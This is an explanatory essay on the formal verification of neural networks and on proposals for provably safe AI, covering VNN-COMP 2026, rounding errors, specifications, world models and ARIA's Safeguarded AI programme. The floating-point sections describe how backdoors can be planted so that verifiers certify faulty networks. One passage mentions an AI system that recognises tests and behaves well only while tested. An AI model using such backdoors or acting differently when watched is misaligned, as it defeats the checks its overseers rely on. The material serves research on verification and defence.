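Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers supply networks, properties and time limits, and each tool must either report that a property holds or produce a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines refined versions of the bounds above with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and received no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the programming agent Claude Code.

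| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The first attempts at the aircraft network problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

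A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the problems for VGG-16, a large network, allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but their structure makes their outputs harder to bound, which matters because language models are transformers too. The researchers who proposed the transformer problems had already simplified the networks, which have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of images correctly.

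Networks trained to be verifiable also tend to be less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove local robustness at ε = 2/255 for 66.0 percent. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 percent. Both networks classified small images into ten classes.

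The competition doesn't require tools to submit proofs. If a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept the answer unless another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties were true, 77 more than the winner could prove. It may have been right, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining cases may not expose an unsound verifier. Elsewhere in the main track, the organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools, including ACT and the winner, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently, which would bring the field closer to how Lean and other proof assistants work.

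### Real numbers and floating point

The proof about the tiny network used arithmetic on real numbers. Deployed networks almost always use floating point, which stores each value as a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216.

Suppose somebody adds a harmless-looking term to the network, so that the score becomes u − v − 10·(1 − d), where d = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. In real arithmetic d is 1, so the new term is 0 and the proof of local robustness still holds.

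| How the computer works out d | d | Score at (2, 1) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, or double precision | 1 | 2 | A |
| Single precision, from left to right | 0 | −8 | B |
| Single precision, subtracting before adding 1 | 1 | 2 | A |

This is Fetzer's gap between the abstract and the physical machine. But the chip works as its makers intended, so the case is more like binary search, where the proof also assumed the wrong arithmetic, than like the stuck memory bit.

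Verifiers do make this kind of mistake. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that showed two verifiers were unsound. According to Murray, they looked for inputs almost exactly ε from the point where the class changes. A year later, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network, meaning behaviour that appears only when triggered. The backdoor exploited numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use.

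Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem. Many verifiers round their bounds outwards, so the range always contains the exact real-number result. But the deployed network does not compute that exact result, so its output can fall outside the range.

To demonstrate this, they planted detectors like d in a network that recognises handwritten digits. When a detector fired, the network's accuracy dropped from 98.11 to 0.11 percent. Some detectors responded to the precision of the arithmetic, others to the order in which the computer adds numbers. On one graphics processor, a backdoor with the second kind of detector was active when the network processed one image at a time and inactive when it processed ten.

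Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks, and each missed at least two of the backdoors. One of these backdoors did not fire in any of the eight computing environments they tried, but they still counted missing it as a failure, since another computer might add the numbers in the order that triggers it. A guarantee that covers every order probably takes a great deal of computation. They therefore expect sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations. This is hard to arrange because, as *TAO* (2025) points out, even repeated runs of a network on the same graphics processor can give slightly different outputs.

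Planted backdoors do not show how often ordinary networks receive false certificates. Murray investigated this with a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions for its own calculations. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only for values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. People use these classifiers with ε between 0.141 and 0.3, and at those distances his search found no test image with a false certificate.

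He then altered the parameters as an attacker might, adding a million to some intermediate values and subtracting its effect later. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost exactly. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, and for the most affected classifier at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

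Murray also offered a repair, which adds a bound on the rounding errors to the largest change the inputs could cause and checks that the score exceeds the total. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. On five of six tasks, the stricter check rejected few additional images. On the sixth, the share of certified images fell by 27 percentage points, though extra measurements recovered more than half of the loss in answers that were both accurate and certified. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images.

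These results make the gap narrower than Fetzer's argument alone would suggest. Once a proof accounts for the rounding rules, its remaining premise is that the chip and its software follow them, as with any verified program. Even proofs in real arithmetic, which ignore rounding, seem to mislead very little about a network that its owners trained honestly, but they are weak protection when the network comes from a stranger.

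The competition's organisers had to settle the same question when a counterexample lay so close to the boundary between two classes that rounding decided its class. In 2026 they gave full points for such a counterexample if it missed by no more than 0.0001. They also did not penalise tools that had reported the property true, so two tools could contradict each other and both be marked correct.

### Nobody has specified a pedestrian

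Suppose the proof and the arithmetic agree perfectly, and a car maker wants a network that recognises pedestrians. Local robustness covers only images whose pixel values are close to those of one photograph that a person has labelled, so it does not define what a pedestrian is.

Two pictures can look the same to a person but differ greatly in some pixel values. If the camera moves so that the picture shifts by one pixel, a black pixel at the edge of a coat may become white. Its value changes by 255, whereas ε = 2/255 allows a change of at most 2, so the proof does not cover the shifted picture. The proof does cover countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce.

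A better specification would have to say which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and anyone who could write that down precisely would be close to having written the detector. For sorting, the specification is much simpler than the program. People train networks largely for tasks where they have plenty of examples and no such specification. Smith had trouble specifying a refrigerator, and a pedestrian is harder to specify because one can appear in any clothes, weather or posture.

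Specifications are easier to write when a network's inputs describe the world in a few numbers. The aircraft networks take five numbers about the state of the aircraft and choose a turn advisory, and researchers have written ten properties for them. Each property can cover a whole region of possible encounters, not just inputs close to one example. This fits Smith's view that flight paths are among the easier parts of the world to describe, though the proof still assumes that the sensors report the five numbers correctly.

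For images, some researchers have replaced arbitrary noise with meaningful changes, such as those caused by a moving camera. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned a robot's camera in a room. Its proposers calculated how each pixel could vary as the camera moved, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

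Another set used a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, and 59 of the properties held. The properties require the controller to stay close to a simpler formula for every image the generator can produce within the given ranges. The proof does not show whether the generator can produce a wet taxiway at dusk. In Ladkin's terms, the generator is a facsimile of the view from the cockpit, and someone has to compare it with the real view.

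### Sentences and harmful answers

Language has no obvious equivalent of a small change in colour, so the competition's language problems turn sentences into points. Their proposers started with medical queries and questions asking whether a chatbot is human. They generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model turned each variant into a point with 30 coordinates, and the proposers drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of one sentence. The property to be proved is that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, puts every point in the box in the intended class.

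Two tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. Most of the boxes therefore contained points that the classifier got wrong. It is hard to say what either result means for a user, because a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof doesn't cover a rephrasing that lands outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turned the sentences into numbers.

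The problems also concern recognising a question, which is easier to specify than giving a harmless answer. Existing formal verification does not readily apply to large language models, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a framework for rigorous bounds on the probability that a model produces a harmful response.

One could calculate such a bound by adding up the probabilities of a language model's answers. The model builds each answer from word fragments and gives every possible answer a probability. Suppose that for one prompt, somebody examines answers with a total probability of 0.92, and finds that harmful answers account for 0.02 and harmless ones for 0.90. The remaining 0.08 could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so the probability of a harmful answer is between 0.02 and 0.10. This is a theorem about the model,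 subject to rounding. The practical obstacle is the number of possible answers. A model with 50,000 word fragments to choose from can produce about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty fragments.

Sampling a model's answers takes less computation than proving something about the network. If 3,000 randomly drawn answers include no harmful ones, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000. At a million answers a day, that still allows up to a thousand harmful ones. The conclusion also holds only if later questions come from the same source as the sampled ones, which is not the case when an attacker chooses questions for their unusual effects. *Lumos* (2025) describes practical certification of language models as statistical, and introduces a programming language for writing the specifications. It criticizes earlier work for mixing the safety requirement with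 the code that tested it, so that policymakers and safety researchers who are not engineers could not check the requirement. A readable specification would let more people notice what it leaves out.

Both kinds of bound depend on how answers are classified as harmful. If another network labels the answers, the theorem is about the ones that network labels harmful. A careful list of bad texts would not solve this problem, because harm depends on more than the text. The same sentence about a dose of medicine may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child.

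### What the outputs cause

An artifact property, such as the output for a given input, depends only on the program or AI model itself. A world effect happens outside the system as a result of running it. McCarthy made the same distinction when he separated a control tower's instructions from a safe landing.

| Statement | Kind | What a proof would need besides the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives every image within ε of this one the same class | Artifact property | The rules of the computer's arithmetic |
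| The probability that the model gives one of these listed answers to this prompt is below 0.001 | Artifact property | The rules of the arithmetic and of the random choices |
| The network detects every pedestrian in front of the car | Neither alone: it compares outputs with the world | A definition of a pedestrian, and a theory of what cameras record |
| The car hits nobody | World effect | All of the above, and a theory of brakes, roads and people |

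Verifiers can already prove some statements that resemble claims about effects in the world. For one set of competition problems, researchers trained a network to control a small drone and asked whether it would bring the drone back to a stable state from a given range of starting points. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 properties and finding counterexamples to 12. But the researchers modeled the drone's motion with a second neural network, trained to approximate its equations of flight. The proofs therefore apply to that model, and they don't establish where a real drone will go if a gust of wind moves it in a way the model does not reproduce.

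## What would a proof that an AI system is safe have to assume?

The proofs about the small drone hold for a model of its flight. In 2023 and 2024 several prominent AI researchers proposed going much further and proving that highly capable AI systems will not harm people. They thought testing was not enough, because testers can miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and an AI system that recognises a test could behave well until it ends. A proof would cover the inputs that testing misses, but harm happens in the world, so the proof would need premises about the world.

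### Machines that ask for a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the bolder of the two main proposals in *Provably safe systems* (2023). It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program meets a specification, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker only 300 lines long. If people trust the checker, an untrusted AI system can write both the program and the proof.

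Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI tools to extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which is easier to verify. They did not expect anyone to verify large networks directly. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy version in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add into a Python program that did the same job. A proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers, including ones that were not in the network's training data. Addition is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is.

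The other half of the proposal is that a chip, drone or DNA synthesis machine would not operate unless it received a proof that the requested action met its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro took up a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Under their scheme, the design software, data centre, DNA machine and drone would each require a proof of safety, so the plan would fail at every stage.

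They also argued that only proof can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reasoned that because computers have only finitely many states, any safety property that can't be proved can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find a way to do it.

This reasoning works for an abstract machine whose rules the axioms fix completely. For a system in the world, a missing proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, which may be impossible in reality. In McCarthy's control tower example, nobody could prove that landings were safe without assuming that aircraft stay off the runway after they leave it. But an airport could have a barrier that keeps them off, even if the axioms did not include it.

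For safety, the opposite case matters more. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible". This is true in any world that satisfies the proof's axioms. But the computer with the stuck memory bit did not satisfy Hoare's axioms, and gave an answer that his theorem ruled out.

### World model, specification, verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro were also among the seventeen researchers who gave the idea a more general form a year later. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

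- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states and what the AI system would then observe. It can give one set of probabilities for these or, where its authors are unsure, many.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. It assigns each combination of AI system and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed.
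- **Verifier.** A procedure that calculates or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that other people can check.

The system qualifies if the number falls within a permitted range, which Dalrymple and colleagues thought the public should ideally help to set.

An example with invented figures shows how the components fit together. A household robot moves at 1 metre a second, looks for people ten times a second, and can stop within half a second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. The world model assumes that people can walk anywhere at any moment, but no faster than 2 metres a second, and that the sensors measure distances correctly. The robot's rule is to stop whenever someone is within 2 metres.

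At the last check before the one that makes the robot stop, everyone is more than 2 metres away. The robot stops at most 0.6 seconds after that check. The robot and a person approach each other at 3 metres a second at most, so they get at most 1.8 metres closer in that time. The robot is therefore more than 0.2 metres from everyone when it stops, and the specification holds in this model.

The specification concerns what happens to people, so it is what McCarthy called an accomplishment specification. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that without a world model one can verify relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes.

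They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: None, because the specification holds in all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 0: None | 4: A logical formula in which neural networks interpret some of the terms | 7: Everything people might want, in every context |
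| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: No quantitative guarantee | 4: An automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For strong guarantees, they say, the verifier must reach level 8 or above. Level 4 for a world model, which the table omits, requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5, which covers every possible world, is less useful than its position suggests. Even a blank page causes a disaster in some possible world, so a specification that holds in all of them can't exclude harm. It can only concern things like outputs, or be conditional.

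### Where the components fall in Smith's diagram

Smith drew a program and its specification on the left, the world on the right, and a model in the middle. The new proposals can be placed on the same diagram:

| Part of the proposals | Place in the diagram | Gap it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Between the program and the model | Whether the AI system meets the specification in the model |
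| World model | The middle | None by itself, but it states assumptions that designers used to leave unstated |
| Expert audits, and monitoring while the system runs | Between the model and the world | Smith's gap, which nobody can close by proof |
| Hardware that checks proofs and detects tampering | Between the model and the world, because a computer is part of the world | Fetzer's gap between the abstract and the physical machine |
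| Safety specification | On the left, beside the program | The difference between what people want and what someone wrote down |

As in 1985, a proof covers only the relation between the program and the model. But the model now describes the AI system's surroundings in enough detail to state what counts as harm, so people can inspect and dispute its assumptions about the world.

Neither side seems to have drawn on the dispute of the 1980s. Dalrymple and colleagues cite nothing by Fetzer, Smith or De Millo in their long list of references. The nearest link is Nancy Leveson, one of the ten people who signed the letter against Fetzer. Dalrymple and colleagues cite her 2012 book on safety engineering, which Tegmark and Omohundro call excellent. In 2024 critics again made Fetzer's point that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. They did not cite him in the fullest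 statement of their case, where they used Mars landers and self-driving cars as examples.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Some of the criticism came from people who use formal methods. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that he liked formal verification and favoured a mix of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claimed. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, objected to the verifier. He reported a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This does not rule out solving most practical cases, and AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. The world model is a harder problem than the verifier.

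An adequate world model would be hard to build for biology. As one application, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that screens orders for DNA and accepts a sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Its world model would have to relate the structure of molecules to disease. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and an infection lasts for days.

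Even with a perfect theory, a proof would require knowing the particular body's state at the start. When researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. The tissue was preserved, so the map did not record the activity of a living brain. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that people would have to infer the starting conditions from data, with suitable caution about what they don't know.

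The critics are right that nobody can simulate an infected person in this detail, but a useful model does not have to. The proponents' most practical reply is to choose narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for deciding when an order is too similar to one of them. The proof would cover only what the machine produces. It would not show that nobody will fall ill, because a new virus would not be on the list and a customer might order harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers and join them.

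People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to inspect, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI system. They propose describing a set of things that people might do and requiring the verifier to check them all. The household robot's model does this, because it doesn't predict where anyone will walk. But the more behaviour such a model allows, the less the AI system can safely do:

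| Fastest movement the model allows | Distance at which the robot must stop |
|---|---|
| 2 metres a second, a brisk walk | 1.8 metres |
| 4 metres a second, a running child | 3.0 metres |
| 10 metres a second, a sprinter | 6.6 metres |

With the last rule, the robot would hardly ever move in an ordinary home. The trade-off is much worse for a chatbot, because people can run only so fast, but there is no comparable limit to how they might react to a sentence. If the proof's model of people allows every possible reaction, only a chatbot that never answers can be proved never to cause harm.

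A third reply is that AI systems could build the models. A language model might write them as probabilistic programs, which include chance, and people could read and test them. Dalrymple and colleagues say the main challenge would be making such models accurate. They also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But the AI system's own model might be a neural network that nobody can inspect. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

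Some critics go further and doubt the physics that a proof would rely on. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the range of conditions where people live, and that the specification can require the system to stay within that range. This answer makes physics one of the safer assumptions. None of the failures in earlier verified systems came from an error in physical theory.

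Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every strategy for AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Engineers also do well with imperfect models. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while the modern rate is below 0.4 percent a decade, an improvement they credit to a better theory of structures. But nobody claims to have proved that a bridge will stand, so the comparison supports using models to reduce risk more than it supports the word "guaranteed".

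### What an imperfect model costs

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. A short calculation shows how much weaker the guarantee becomes.

Suppose a proof shows that, in the model, the probability of harm within T steps is at most ε. Suppose also that at each step, whatever has happened before, the model's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most δ. We can then think of the world as following the model except for an occasional surprise, which has a probability of at most δ at each step. The chance of at least one surprise in T steps is at most T times δ. If there is no surprise, harm happens in the world only when it happens in the model, and the probability of that is at most ε. Therefore:

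```
probability of harm in the world  ≤  ε + T·δ
```

If ε is one in a million (10⁻⁶), δ is one in a hundred thousand (10⁻⁵), and T is 1,000 steps, the result is 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 100.

| ε, from the proof | δ, from the model | Steps | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.010001 |
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.000002 |
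| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000,000 | None, since the sum exceeds 1 |

Almost all the risk in the first row comes from the model. Making the proof perfect (second row) hardly changes the bound, while making the model ten thousand times more accurate (third row) lowers it about five thousandfold. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a proof that rules out harm entirely. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per step, they would expect the system to stay safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.990.

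The bound is a worst case because it counts every surprise as harmful. Most of what a model leaves out is harmless, such as the patient's taste in music in Smith's hospital example. The true risk may be far below 1 in 100, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

People can only estimate δ by observation. If 300,000 steps pass without a surprise, we can say with 95 percent confidence that surprises happen less often than once in 100,000 steps. At one step a second, that takes three and a half days. Supporting a δ of 10⁻⁹ the same way would take 3 billion steps, or about 95 years. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same and that someone would recognise a surprise.

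A capable AI system makes this worse, because the bound requires δ to hold whatever has happened before, including in situations that the AI system itself brings about. Suppose it compares thousands of plans and picks the best one that the verifier approves. Some plans will look good only because the world model is wrong about them, and a search for the best plan will tend to find these. Dalrymple and colleagues note a similar danger for specifications, where a stand-in for "harm" may match actual harm in normal situations but stop matching it once an AI system optimises for it. The same applies to a world model, so an error rate measured in ordinary use may be much too low.

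### Watching for a model that no longer fits

Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the world model, a backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. A self-driving car can't safely switch off on a motorway, so the backup needs its own specification and a model that makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

If the monitor caught nine surprises out of ten in time, and the backup always worked, the model's contribution to the risk in the example would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. They also suggest proving safety for a short period and renewing the proof when it ends. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't reduce the model's contribution to the risk unless people improve the model between proofs. A hundred proofs for ten steps each still cover 1,000 steps, with the same δ at each step.

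A monitor can detect only mismatches that show up in the data. At Thule the moon's echoes looked just like echoes from missiles, so a monitor that compared the radar signals with the designers' model would have found no mismatch. A backup also has to act before the damage is done, since a DNA machine can pause while someone investigates but cannot recall a parcel it has already sent.

### Tampering, and the wrong machine

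The 1980s dispute was mostly about hardware that fails by accident. An AI system or a human attacker may cause the failure deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They cite work on Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker can produce something like Fetzer's faulty memory at will, so the rate at which bits flip by chance no longer measures the risk.

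Tegmark and Omohundro rely on tamper detection. A protected device would have sensors for conditions such as temperature, acceleration and electric fields, and would erase its secret keys if someone interfered with it. They would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. They admit that an adversary with enough energy can destroy any hardware, and that an enemy can easily disable a device that shuts itself down when attacked. They also list as unsolved the problem of bounding the errors that arise when people describe a physical device as a computation, which are part of δ.

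A proof also has to be about the right machine. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that countries or companies that distrust each other could check the same certificate, as treaty partners check each other's nuclear activities. Anyone can check a proof about a chip's design, but a buyer can't easily tell whether a particular chip has that design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence about the system behind it. Ammann lists this as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, writing that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

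### The British programme

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds to take on risky research. It is the largest attempt so far to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed the programme and initially led it.

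ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems. ARIA wanted safety guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results to real problems.

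In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the second part. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon exist anyway. He also thought he would more likely than not reject every team applying for the money. He now wanted a broader set of tools, and the programme moved the £18 million set aside for training AI systems into building them. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

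Ammann, who took over from him, wrote that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would shift its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The new plan assumes less about the world, at least at first. A firewall's specification concerns which messages pass through it, so the proof needs a model of computers and attackers but not of human biology. The plan also has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board. That result is evidence about attacks on software and does not show that the helicopter could not crash.

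Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where models of the physical world become unavoidable. As AI systems take over the proving, she expects the need for trust to become concentrated in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she has funded research on helping people write and check them. For complex scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, she suggests verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. In 1985 Smith wanted to use the term "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" for every proof about a program.

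The programme runs until the end of 2027. In May 2026, Ammann said it still had to produce its demonstrations, and Ammann was deciding how to spend the remaining money for applications. Writing and checking proofs have advanced faster than the other parts of the original proposal, and in the example above they account for one ten-thousandth of the risk.
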